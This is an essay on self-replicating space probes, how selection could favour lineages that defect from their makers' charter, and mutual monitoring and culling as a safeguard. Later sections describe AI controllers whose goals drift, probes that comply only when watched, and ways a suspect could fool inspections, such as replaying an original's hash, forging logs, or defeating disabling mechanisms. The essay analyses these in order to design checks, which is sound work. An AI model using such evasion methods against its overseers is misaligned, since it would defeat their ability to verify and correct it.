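# Mutual monitoring and culling among self-replicating space probes

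## Self-replicating probes and selection for replication

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. One launch could in principle populate a whole galaxy, because every probe that arrives can build more. But after thousands of generations of copying, probes may no longer do what their makers wanted, and those that prioritize their own replication may come to outnumber the rest. Mutual monitoring and culling is one proposed safeguard, in which the probes inspect one another and disable those that deviate.

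### How one launch could fill a galaxy

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes von Neumann's design as three working units and a tape. A building unit makes whatever machine the tape specifies, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape specifies all three units, the machine builds a copy of itself with its own tape. Because the copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. A probe adds engines, mining equipment and a controller, the AI that decides what the probe does, including when it replicates.

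Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a probe that weighs about 10.7 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and cruises at 12 percent of the speed of light. On arrival it lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a moon of a gas giant. The seed spends 500 years building a factory, which then produces one new probe every 500 years, so a generation takes roughly a thousand years. Freitas meant the design to show plausibility, not to serve as a blueprint. The engineering remains in dispute, and recent sceptics include the metallurgist Peter Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

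If self-replicating probes can be built, a population that doubles each generation would pass 100 billion, about the number of stars in the galaxy, after 37 generations. Crossing the galaxy would take longer. Suppose that stars lie 5 light-years apart and that a probe takes 500 years to reach the next star and another 500 to reproduce. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide then takes 20,000 hops and 20 million years. This is within the range of early estimates by Hart, Tipler and Jones, which Wiley (2011) gives as 4 million to 300 million years in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. All of these times are short compared with the age of the galaxy, but 20,000 hops also require 20,000 successive rounds of copying.

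### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Natural selection operates in any population, living or not, whose members differ, if their offspring inherit the differences and the differences affect how many offspring they leave. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory. The chapter *More Recent Developments* reports that when copying was slightly noisy and memory and processor time were scarce, faster replicators took over, and then parasites appeared that hijacked their neighbours' code to reproduce.

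Probes could meet the same conditions. Suppose their makers give every probe a charter, the goals and rules that the whole fleet is meant to keep, which requires it to survey its star system thoroughly before launching two daughters. One probe's controller comes to give replication slightly more weight than the charter allows. The probe cuts its survey short and launches an average of 2.2 daughters, which inherit its priorities. A probe and all its descendants form a lineage. This one is a defecting lineage because its inherited behaviour breaks the fleet's rules in favour of its own replication.

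If the two lineages start with equal numbers, the ratio of defectors to loyal probes grows by a factor of 2.2/2 = 1.1 in each generation. After 50 generations it is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, and defectors make up more than 99 percent of all probes. The absolute numbers are unrealistic, since 2⁵⁰ is about ten thousand times the number of stars in the galaxy, but the ratio still holds as long as losses and crowding thin both lineages in the same proportion. The descendants of a single defector among a million loyal probes would equal the loyal lineage in number after about 145 generations, or about 1,400 if their advantage were 1 percent instead of 10. Both figures are well below the 20,000 hops the fleet has to make.

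The calculation assumes that daughter probes inherit the trait and that the extra daughters find somewhere to settle. The older dispute is over whether deviations would arise at all and, if they did, whether they would be inherited.

### Would the copies ever differ?

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist, because otherwise their probes would already be here. Physics Today published readers' replies to him in 1982 as *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, including a letter from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford answered that such machines would mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees faithful copying and cosmic rays would steadily alter the stored instructions. He wrote that they might "change their motivations" and compete with their makers for raw materials.

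A year later the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made this central to their own reply to Tipler. They argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might destroy its makers' world or escape every limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. The scale of that catastrophe depends partly on their assumed rate of replication, which, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out, was much higher than Tipler's.

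Tipler had addressed mutation in the 1980 paper they were attacking. He conceded the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for it and build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to keep any mutant from ever operating. A checksum is a short number computed from a long file. The daughter probe recomputes it on receipt, and a mismatch reveals the corruption. Error-correcting codes also store enough redundant information to repair the damage. As evidence that such methods work, Wiley cites ordinary computer memory, which leaks charge so fast that the machine must rewrite every bit many times a second, yet almost never lets an error through uncorrected.

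The arithmetic supports Wiley. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, which he notes is far fewer than the cell divisions in one human body. A good 64-bit checksum misses a random corruption about once in 18 billion billion cases. Even if every replication produced one corrupted file, the chance that any of them went undetected would be less than one in a hundred million. Random bit-flips in stored code are therefore unlikely to be the origin of a defecting lineage.

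A checksum protects a lineage only while each probe computes it and acts on the result, so a fault in a probe's checking machinery removes the protection from all its descendants. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes a related risk. If one mechanism governs both how a probe recognises its own kind and what it consumes, a single mutation can disturb both. The usual answer is to layer defences. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes combining error correction with a cap on the number of generations, and states that this would prevent evolutionary divergence.

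Ellery (2022) proposed the cap on generations in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, modelling it on the limit that shortening chromosome ends place on cell division. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains that each probe's memory begins with a tail of blank cells. The copier skips the cell it starts on, so each generation loses one. When the tail runs out, further copying deletes parts of the instructions themselves. Fifty generations at 5 light-years a hop reach only 250 light-years, so a fleet meant for the whole galaxy needs either far longer hops or a tail thousands of cells long. A tail that long would allow thousands of generations of selection. Any lineage whose copier stopped skipping cells would also gain a very large reproductive advantage.

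Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, located the weak point in manufacturing. Machines cut, weld and weigh with finite accuracy, and a slightly inaccurate machine builds a slightly worse successor "without a single bit being changed" in the software. Biologists call the runaway version of this process error catastrophe, and had already studied it in ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, including those of new ribosomes. The error rate settles at a stable level if accuracy is above a critical threshold, but otherwise each generation is worse than the last until production stops.

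Kowald illustrates the low-accuracy case with a toy model. A probe's functional status after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ, and the time it needs to replicate is T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d), where S_d is the level at which replication fails. If probes lose 5 percent of their function per generation (q = 0.95) and replication fails at 10 percent of full function, the line breaks down after 45 generations. If each generation travels 5 light-years, the fleet never gets beyond 225 light-years. Its expansion also slows well before then, with the first 100 light-years taking 29,000 years and the next 100 taking 114,000.

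Kowald grants that a probe could avoid error catastrophe in principle, but argues on economic grounds that it won't. Mortal builders want results within a few thousand years, and extra precision takes time and equipment, so the design that replicates fastest will fall below the critical accuracy. This is the weaker half of the argument, because it has to hold for every builder. Kowald also gives every probe the same rate of decay. If some lineages decayed more slowly, they would travel further, and the probes at the edge of the expansion would mostly descend from them. Error catastrophe is almost reassuring for the problem of control, though, because a lineage that wears out within 225 light-years does not overrun a galaxy.

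### Changes of goal that a checksum misses

The argument over copying treats a probe's goals as part of a file. Kowald writes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission", which suits a machine that executes a fixed program. Tipler, however, assumed a constructor with intelligence comparable to a human's, and expected its makers to radio it new instructions after it arrived. Wiley wants a probe with deep powers of introspection that can also notice when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. Such a controller learns, and has to decide what its charter requires in situations the charter's writers did not foresee. Over centuries it might reinterpret a rule, or come to treat replication as the point of the mission rather than a means of exploring, even if every bit of its original code still matched the checksum.

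Wiley proposes that we dismiss any scenario about rogue probes that would seem absurd for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy. This test counts against fears of crude malfunction, but it supports the fear that probes will change their goals, since thoughtful people revise their aims and their descendants revise them further. The intelligence that would help a probe recognise a defective daughter would also equip it to reconsider its own instructions.

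Whether such changes contribute to selection depends on what a parent passes on. If each daughter starts from a sealed copy of the original code, it inherits nothing its parent learned, and the second condition for selection mostly fails. But the daughter also loses centuries of experience in mining, repair and navigation. If the parent passes on its current state, the daughter inherits the skills and the altered goals together, and error correction preserves the altered goals as reliably as it once preserved the charter. In 1991, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin described a stronger form of this, in which artificial organisms deliberately redesign themselves and pass on the new design, as *More Recent Developments* recounts. Copying fidelity is therefore different from goal integrity, which means that a controller still pursues the goals in the charter. Engineers know a good deal about securing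 copying fidelity.

### Competition at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that geography would strengthen selection among colonists with heritable differences, whatever the origin of those differences. His model applies equally well to probes. In it, a colony grows at one star, then launches seeds towards others. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies act on their own values, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so each star goes to whoever lands first.

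Let G be the number of a colony's seeds that survive to found new colonies, x the distance they travel and T the time from one landing to the next. The frontier advances at speed x/T. If G is above 1 there, some colonists could give up a little of that growth to launch sooner or fly further, and they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This process stops only when G falls to 1. At a stable frontier, an average of one seed per colony succeeds, however many it launches, and colonists have put all the resources they can into speed. A lineage that diverts resources to surveys or restraint falls behind and reaches the good stars after others have taken them.

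In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that selection for replication requires enough variation among colonists, enough stability in their character across generations, and enough generations. He estimated at least a 5 percent chance that these conditions hold for at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also acknowledged that the colonization race selects only weakly against colonists who set a small fraction of their resources aside once they are far behind the frontier.

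In a 2012 reply on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation can postpone its other goals while it expands. He compared a civilisation that wants only to expand with one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can expand almost as fast as the first, then turn to its real purpose when no free territory is left. Its probes must carry instructions for that purpose, but these are a tiny part of the data a probe has to store anyway. If they slow a probe by one part in a trillion, it trails by a hundredth of a light-year after travelling ten billion light-years. Cosmic expansion also puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, which limits the time selection has to magnify so small a handicap. A commenter on the post, apparently Hanson, accepted the logic and added that the strategy demands a great deal of foresight and self-control.

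The reply works for goals that can wait until after the expansion. But a charter may also contain rules that apply during the expansion, such as a limit on the number of daughters or an order to leave inhabited systems alone. These rules slow a lineage down, so a lineage that drops them gains an immediate advantage. Even a deferred goal must survive, unused, through every generation of the expansion, and during that time a probe that has lost the goal behaves the same way as one that has kept it.

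Hanson's 2008 essay describes the opposite extreme, in which a strong and stable central government keeps all colonists nearly the same in character for a million years, and each colonist works to prevent deviation in neighbours, descendants and future selves. Under mutual monitoring, the probes do this work. Some or all of them act as enforcers and inspect one another for evidence about hardware, software, goals and conduct. An enforcer that suspects another probe of breaching the charter can quarantine it, which stops it from replicating, launching or transmitting. The enforcer can also cull the probe by destroying it or permanently ending its ability to replicate.

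## What makes a probe a defector

A fleet needs a definition of deviance before its enforcers can cull deviant probes. The definition biologists use for cheating among cells and microbes carries over to machines fairly well. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. A cancer cell that divides beyond the normal limits meets this definition even though it has no intentions.

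Cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather to form spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* defines a strain as a defector if it produces significantly fewer spores on its own than its ancestor did, and as a cheater only if it also gains an advantage over cooperative strains by exploiting them. Probes that cull defectors shouldn't wait for proof of such an advantage, because a lineage that has visibly outgrown its neighbours has already spread.

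A probe can be defined as a defector if it has a tendency to break a charter rule that applies to it, if breaking the rule would tend to increase the number of its descendants, and if those descendants would inherit the tendency. Its motives don't matter, nor does whether it succeeds. A probe that keeps the rules only while others are watching is therefore a defector even before it breaks one. The definition excludes a probe that wrecks an inhabited planet through a freak malfunction, because selection will not spread the fault, though its neighbours may still urgently need to stop it.

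### Damage, adaptation and disagreement

Most damage is easy to tell from defection because it doesn't help a probe reproduce. A cracked telescope, for example, makes a probe's survey worse but doesn't lead to extra daughters. But radiation might ruin the counter that records launches, so that the probe launches three daughters when the charter allows two. If it builds them from an intact plan, their counters work, and repairing the parent fixes the problem. If the fault has entered the plan, the lineage is defecting, even though no probe in it chose to defect. Living cells also try repair first. As Ellery describes, a cell that cannot mend its DNA either stops dividing permanently or destroys itself.

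Local adaptation changes only what the charter leaves open. For example, a probe whose moon lacks nickel might build its frames from another alloy. After an authorised change of goals, the old rule no longer applies, so departing from it is not a violation. Honest disagreement over what a rule means is more difficult, because two probes can agree on every fact about a launch and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

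AI developers already face this problem when they use language models to judge whether other models have followed written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models of the time assessed 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent of the responses as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 percent. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than mistakes. They had set out to strain the rules, so judges would presumably disagree less about routine conduct.

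More capable judges would make fewer mistakes, but capability alone doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) treats ambiguity as inherent in rules written in natural language. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel of five judge models disagreed less when told how to interpret the rules. A fleet could give its enforcers the same kind of guidance and treat a persistent split among them as evidence that the rule is unclear.

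The charter might also count a rule as broken only when a probe's conduct violates it on every reasonable reading. This protects honest probes, but even among lineages that all read the charter sincerely, selection will favor those whose reading permits more launches, because they will leave more descendants. Rules about replication therefore need numbers and dates, even if the rest of the charter can stay in ordinary prose.

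### Design, conduct and goals

An enforcer cannot directly observe a probe's tendency to defect. The simplest substitute is to compare the probe with a reference design and treat any difference as defection. Like a checksum, this comparison detects corrupted code but misses goals that the probe's controller has learned. It also flags probes with harmless differences, such as an unusual alloy.

Immunologists have had a similar argument over whether foreign origin or danger triggers an immune attack. Most long followed the virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who held that the body attacks whatever is foreign and spares whatever is its own. Yet healthy bodies tolerate fetuses and gut bacteria, and they sometimes attack their own stressed cells. *The danger theory* describes the immunologist Polly Matzinger's alternative, in which danger is the trigger. Origin is also hard to infer from structure.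 *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues, 2025) notes that the molecular sequences of "self" and "non-self" have almost indistinguishable distributions.

An enforcer could instead ignore design and look for forbidden acts, above all unlicensed launches. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every colonising probe carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. It would block any launch from its star system unless the new probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against racing for resources. Policing launches makes sense because a defecting lineage cannot reach other stars without them. A ship like Freitas's, with some ten million tonnes of fuel, would also be hard to hide from an observer in the same system. The equivalent in the body is metastasis, which *Multicellular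 cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) classifies as cheating on the requirement that cells stay with their tissue of origin.

An enforcer that judges probes only by their conduct will miss one that is waiting to defect. It will also act too late to prevent any act that does irreversible harm the first time. And it may condemn a probe that launches without a licence because its star is about to flare and the licensing authority is 30 light-years away.

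Testing a controller's goals comes closest to the definition, since those goals usually explain what it tends to do. But the test would pass the probe with the broken launch counter, whose goals are sound, and fail a controller that doubts the charter but obeys it anyway. It also works only if the founders had settled intentions about situations they may never have imagined.

None of these tests justifies culling in every case, but enforcers can use them for different purposes. They can inspect a probe more closely if it has an odd design or a suspicious goal, and act against it if it clearly breaches a launch rule. They can't wait for a breach if the act would be so destructive that they have to prevent the first instance, so they would have to rely on evidence of goals and preparations, which brings a higher risk of error.

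### How much variation to permit

No two probes will be identical, so a design test must allow some variation. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* suggests defining "self" as a region of parameter space around the reference design, within which small mutations are acceptable. A "kill" code would disable any newly built probe that fell outside this region. The paper advises against such a code if it ties foraging to self-recognition, but the paper's aim is to keep the number of probes growing, whichever version prevails.

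Let x be a list of a probe's measurements and r the same list for the reference design. The probe passes if d(x, r) ≤ ε, where d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. The founders can weight the measurements so that frame material counts for almost nothing and the number of daughters counts for a lot. This weighting is useful because selection pushes lineages to the limit of the tolerance in whichever direction allows the fastest replication. If the tolerance on launches is 5 percent, most probes will eventually launch 5 percent more daughters than the founders planned.

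The choice of r matters even more than the size of ε. If each parent compares its daughter with itself, the reference moves with every generation. A lineage in which each daughter may launch 1 percent more probes than its parent can double its launch rate in 70 generations without any parent detecting a violation. In general, n steps of size ε can take a lineage nε from its origin. Selection gives the steps a direction. Random steps would partly cancel out, and 20,000 of them would typically leave a lineage only about 141 steps from its origin (the square root of 20,000).

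The immune system may have this weakness. Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, defends a "discontinuity theory" in which immune cells respond to sudden change and tolerate whatever appears slowly, including foreign microbes. The theory predicts that the immune system attacks fast-growing tumours but not slow-growing ones. Mauffette Denis and colleagues reproduced the effect in a mathematical model of infection. Infections that grew faster than a threshold rate were eliminated, while slower ones settled into permanent coexistence with a weak immune response unless they were very large at the start. Pradeu acknowledges that experiments may overturn the theory. If it is right, tolerance of slow change suits a body that depends on its microbes and lives for decades. It would suit a fleet of probes much less well, because slow changes could accumulate over 20,000 generations.

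Comparing every probe with a fixed original prevents this kind of drift, because every generation, from the first to the ten-thousandth, must stay within the same distance ε of the founders' design. But it also permanently rules out any larger change, even a better engine or a correction to a badly written rule. One remedy is to fix only the parts that govern replication and inspection and let the rest vary. Another is to let a legitimate authority replace the reference design through amendments that probes can authenticate, which requires the fleet to agree on who that authority is.

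### Four difficult cases

A probe that lands in a system rich in metals might finish a daughter every 300 years instead of Freitas's 500. An enforcer that looked only at growth rates would flag it. But if the charter limits the number of launches and not their pace, the probe has broken no rule, and its daughters will slow down again wherever material is scarce. Maley and colleagues stress that a healthy body regulates cell division in response to signals rather than simply suppressing it. Cancer cells often keep dividing under starvation, when healthy cells stop. An enforcer could therefore check whether a fast-growing lineage slows down when its resources run short.

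A controller might also conclude that the charter is morally wrong. For example, a charter might tell probes to mine any moon without complex life, and a controller might come to believe that microbes deserve protection too. If it refuses to mine, and so builds no daughters, it breaks a rule but puts its own lineage at a disadvantage, so it is not a defector. If it launches extra daughters to spread its view, it is a defector even if the view is correct. Ellery observes that uncontrolled replication is not undesirable in itself and that its ethics depend on its purpose. The term "defector" therefore identifies a threat to the charter, whether or not the charter is worth defending. Culling controllers for their opinions alone would also be unwise, because the survivors would learn to conceal theirs.

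Light-lag can also make an obedient probe look like a defector, because its neighbours may see it follow a new order that they have not yet received. Broadcasting the order in all directions would prevent this. The order would travel straight to each neighbour at the speed of light, so it would arrive no later than light from the obeying probe, which can leave only after the order has reached that probe. The problem arises when someone sends the order to one probe alone, or when a neighbour misses the transmission. An enforcer should rule out both before it treats unexplained conduct as defection.

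Even when a broadcast works perfectly, a probe can mistake a compliant neighbour for a defector. Suppose an order banning further launches reaches one probe in year 10 and a second probe, 8 light-years further along the same line, in year 18. The first probe will go on seeing the second's launches until year 26, all of them lawful when they took place. For the definition of a defector, then, a rule "applies" to a probe only once the probe could have received it.

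In the last case, two lineages drift apart until each finds the other deviant and appears to have a duty to cull it. Measuring how much they differ can't show which one defected, because the difference is the same from either side. They need a common reference, but each may hold its own copy of the original charter and claim that the other's is corrupt. A vote among the surrounding probes would be misleading if one lineage had defected long ago, because the faster replicator would by then have the most votes. A digital signature from the founders would identify the authentic text, provided that both lineages still check signatures honestly.

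Two lineages can hold the same charter and read it differently. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* models a similar disagreement, in which agents decide whom to help based on reputation, but each assesses reputations privately. Once errors in assessment are more than negligible, cooperators start refusing to help one another, and the only evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace, is always to defect. This holds even when the recipient's benefit is 20 times the helper's loss. Withholding help is much milder than culling, so the model illustrates how cooperation can fail but does not forecast a war between probes. It still gives a reason against letting each lineage enforce its private reading of a long charter.

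### Lock-in, moral standing and a narrow charter

Any method that keeps probes faithful to their founders also preserves the founders' mistakes. Culling makes this worse because probes that notice a rule is bad are among the most likely to depart from it, and so to be culled. Forethought acknowledges that its own proposed code may close off moral and social progress if it covers too much and is too hard to update. No past government has had the power to fix its laws indefinitely. But if the code covers too little or is too easy to update, rogue actors can work around it or rewrite it.

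Culling might also kill beings whose lives matter morally. If probes are as wise as Wiley supposes, destroying one for its convictions looks much like executing a person. The worry is greater because defection, as defined, requires no bad intention, and a daughter that inherits a forbidden tendency has done nothing to deserve destruction. A probe could instead lose its ability to replicate while its controller keeps running, like the damaged cell that stops dividing but goes on living. This would do less harm than destroying the probe, but it would still be a grave thing to do to an innocent mind.

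The best answer to both objections is to forbid very little. Forethought would have its nightwatchmen enforce property rights, forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and otherwise let the inhabitants of each system govern themselves. Enforcement could be stricter where the stakes are higher. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until people have thought carefully about the code. It also suggests perhaps switching the nightwatchmen off once settled galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, though that would leave later suffering unchecked. Under such a code, the probe that wanted to protect microbes could argue for its view and act on it at home. Culling would be limited to cases that resemble defending others, which is easier to justify even if the probe has full moral standing.

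A short charter also produces fewer false charges. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* treats a violation of any one rule as a violation of the whole set. If an inspection has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach of any given rule, and the errors are independent, an innocent probe faces a 64 percent chance of a false charge under 50 rules and an 8 percent chance under four. The same paper holds that a judge who finds no breach but is unsure about one rule should be unsure about the whole set, so a long charter would also leave many innocent probes under suspicion.

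A narrow charter still needs interpreting. Enforcers cannot apply a ban on astronomical suffering without deciding which systems can suffer, and property rights mean little until someone decides who owns an unsettled star. The founders would also have to give up enforcing most of their mission. A lineage that skipped its surveys to launch sooner would break no rule, and would outgrow the lineages that did theirs, unless the launch rule set an earliest date as well as a maximum number.

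Much also depends on whether the enforcers would stay within such a small remit. Forethought calls this a crux and would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

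## How one probe could check another's goals

Any guarantee about a nightwatchman, or accusation of defection, requires evidence about a controller's goals. One probe can ask another about its goals, watch what it does, compare its program with other copies, demand a signed statement of the software it is running, or study the controller's internal workings. The evidence gets stronger in roughly that order, and most of it gets harder to collect as the probes get farther apart.

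### Reports and visible conduct

A probe's own report is the easiest evidence to get. A loyal probe with a broken launch counter will report the fault if it knows about it, so asking can catch honest failures. Asking does little against a defector, which has every reason to answer as a loyal probe would. A controller whose goals have shifted gradually through learning may also sincerely describe the ones it started with. A report is still useful because it commits the probe to details that others can check. If a probe claims two launches and a neighbour has seen three, the neighbour has learned something about the probe's honesty.

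*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, suggests that replicating machines left to themselves might come to rely on weak evidence of kinship. Close structural inspection would reveal whether a machine was friend or foe, so submitting to inspection would be risky. The machines would probably exchange signals of kinship instead, which an unrelated machine could learn to give.

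Conduct is harder to fake, because a ship like Freitas's, at 10.7 million tonnes, is hard to hide. Suppose the charter allows a probe to build two daughters of that size, and an inspector in the same system can measure how much the probe has mined to within 5 percent. The error on the 21.4 million tonnes needed for two ships would be about a tenth of a ship, so the inspector could clearly detect a third under construction. But the 443-tonne seed of a second factory would be too small to detect this way. The inspector would have to find that factory later, from the heat it gives off while working.

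A complete record of launches, energy use and construction shows that a probe has kept the rules so far, but it does little to expose a defector that is waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose one probe in a thousand is waiting to defect, and one in ten of those makes a visible slip within 500 years. A clean record for that long lowers the chance that a probe is a defector from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,110.

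### Comparing programs

The NASA volume also contains an early proposal for checking the program itself. *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley, 1980), a personal note printed as an appendix, describes a hypothetical machine shop run by mobile robots called factons, which could build a second shop and copy their own programs into its robots. Bradley suggested that replicas compare their self-replication programs. If two differ, they consult a third or fourth replica, locate the error and correct it.

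This works well against random damage. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted at a given point, the chance that at least two out of three are corrupted there is about 0.03 percent. The comparison also needs little bandwidth. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that a lunar factory's replication program would need no more than about 10¹² bits. Two probes could divide a program of that size into a million blocks and exchange a hash of each one, which is a more secure kind of checksum, often 256 bits long. The hashes would total 32 megabytes and show which blocks differed. Consulting a third probe 5 light-years away would take ten years, which is short compared with the 500 years that Freitas's factory needs to build a daughter.

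Copies that inherit the same change cannot serve as independent checks on one another. If a parent's program changed before it built three daughters, all three will carry the change, and adding more inspectors to the vote does not help if they inherited it too. Comparing two probes reveals only what has changed since their last common ancestor. To find a change that is 100 generations old, a probe needs a copy from a line that split off before the change, and at 5 light-years a hop the two lines may each have travelled more than 500 light-years since. The nearest probes will often be the closest relatives, so the easiest comparison tends to be the least informative.

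When copies disagree, probes need a way to decide which one is right. Bradley's test of correctness was the ability to self-replicate. That is sensible for a machine shop, where the worry is breakdown, but a defecting lineage would pass easily. *Feasibility*, another part of the NASA study, describes a stricter version called the Fertility Test, in which a robot builds a replica that must then build one of its own. Success shows that the replica inherited the ability to reproduce, but not whether it inherited any restraint. Probes would do better to compare disputed copies with a text signed by the founders.

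Two probes with identical replication programs could still have very different launch policies, so it matters which part of the program they compare. Bradley divided a machine's memory into two parts. One held the instructions for reproducing the basic shop, and the other held everything else, including any program for building vehicles to carry replica shops to new locations. A probe's launch rules would probably belong in the second part, which Bradley expected to differ between types of machine.

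Bradley also warned that a facton with an aberrant program might behave like a virus. It would enter a healthy shop, use the machines there to build only factons of its own type, then copy its program into them. The shop's own program could stay intact and match every other replica's. As Freitas and Gilbreath note, a machine can follow instructions without knowing what they will make. An inspector therefore has to check the instructions a factory is carrying out, including any that arrived with a visiting facton.

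### What a matching hash proves

Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. With a good hash, this holds even against an adversary, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. But a match shows only that the files are identical, not that the goals they encode are good. Suppose the founders trained their controller badly, so that it values replication for its own sake but has not yet been in a situation that would reveal this. Every faithful copy will have the correct hash and the same bad goal. A match therefore gives the founders no reason to trust a copy more than they trusted the original.

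Comparing hashes stops working once the probes' controllers start to learn. A probe that has spent a century mining ice around a red dwarf no longer has the same internal state as a sister probe around a brighter star, so their hashes differ even if both have kept their original goals. An inspector therefore can't use a mismatch to tell whether another probe's goals have changed.

One response is to hash only the part that never changes, such as the original code, but this leaves out what the controller has learned, which is where a new goal is most likely to be. Another is to have each probe log its experience, with hashes of its internal state at regular intervals. An inspector could start from one recorded state, run the approved learning procedure on the logged experience, and check whether it produces the next recorded state.

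Replaying the whole log would take as much computing as the original learning did, so an inspector would probably replay only a sample. Suppose a 500-year log has 6,000 monthly segments and the inspector replays 60 at random. If the probe has falsified 5 percent of the log, the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of catching it. If it has falsified a single month, the chance is 1 percent, and one month may be long enough to install a new goal. Even a flawless replay proves only that the approved procedure produced the controller from the logged experience. The probe might have invented that experience by feeding its own sensors scenes designed to push the learning in a particular direction, and real experience can also change a controller's goals without any cheating.

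A third option is to keep the learning controller from authorizing launches. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect replicators to be safer if their control instructions are less abstract. A short fixed program could hold the keys to the launch system and release them only when a few measurable conditions were met. Inspectors could read that program and check its hash indefinitely. However, the learning controller would still run the factory and could build a ship that doesn't need the keys.

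### Signed statements and response times

A probe running an altered program could keep the founders' original in storage and send the original's hash whenever a neighbour asks for a comparison. Engineers address this problem in ordinary computers with attestation. A security chip records a hash of each piece of software as it loads, then signs the record with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector includes a new random number in every request, and the chip signs that too, so the computer cannot reuse an old answer.

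A valid signature shows that a chip holding the right key recorded this software. It doesn't rule out changes made after the software was loaded. More importantly, its reliability depends on who made the chip. On Earth, a manufacturer vouches that the key exists only inside the hardware, and the computer's owner normally lacks the equipment to extract it. A probe's chip is made by its parent, which could keep a copy of the key or build a chip that signs whatever the controller wants.

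Chips from a trusted source would not be enough to verify a probe's goals, since the probe has the tools to take them apart. Freitas and Gilbreath considered hard-wiring rules into replicating machines and concluded that the machines could rewire themselves. They thought that spreading the wiring throughout the machine or leaving it out of the machine's stored description might not help, because a machine can work out its own structure by inspection. Their team listed four abilities that a machine would need to find and defeat a disabling mechanism inside it: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. The team left open whether these were enough. An autonomous probe that repairs itself and adapts to unfamiliar moons would probably have all four.

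One form of attestation relies on timing instead of a secret key. The inspector sends a random number, which the suspect uses to read its whole memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum. The inspector knows the correct result and how long the calculation should take on the suspect's hardware. If the suspect has altered part of its memory, then to return the correct checksum it has to check before each read whether the read falls in that part, and substitute the original contents if it does. If this adds 5 percent to a two-second calculation, the correct answer arrives a tenth of a second late.

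The inspector needs to be close by because it has to subtract the time the signals spent travelling. An error of 15,000 kilometres in the distance changes the round trip by a tenth of a second, as much as the cheating did. From 5 light-years away, the inspector would need to know the distance to about one part in three billion. The obvious way to measure the distance is to time the return of a signal, which depends on the suspect replying promptly.

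Even if the inspector knew the exact distance, the suspect could pass the question to a faster computer or to one that holds the original software. A nearby inspector can look for such a helper, count the suspect's memory chips and block its radio during the test. An inspector at another star can do none of this. If that star is five light-years away, the inspector waits ten years for an answer that is five years out of date when it arrives. The suspect can also load different software as soon as it has replied, whereas an inspector in the same workshop can repeat the test every few seconds.

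At close range, timing can show that a known machine is running known software, but neither timing nor a matching hash establishes whether that software has good goals.

### Studying the controller directly

The most direct evidence comes from the controller's internals. Freitas and Gilbreath write that an inspecting machine could, in principle, identify another machine's parts and their arrangement, compare this structure with the stored description, simulate the machine's behaviour, or build a duplicate and watch it run. Comparing the structure with the description is valuable because a machine may no longer match its records. If the records match the founders' plans but the hardware doesn't, the inspector would detect a difference that comparing programs would miss.

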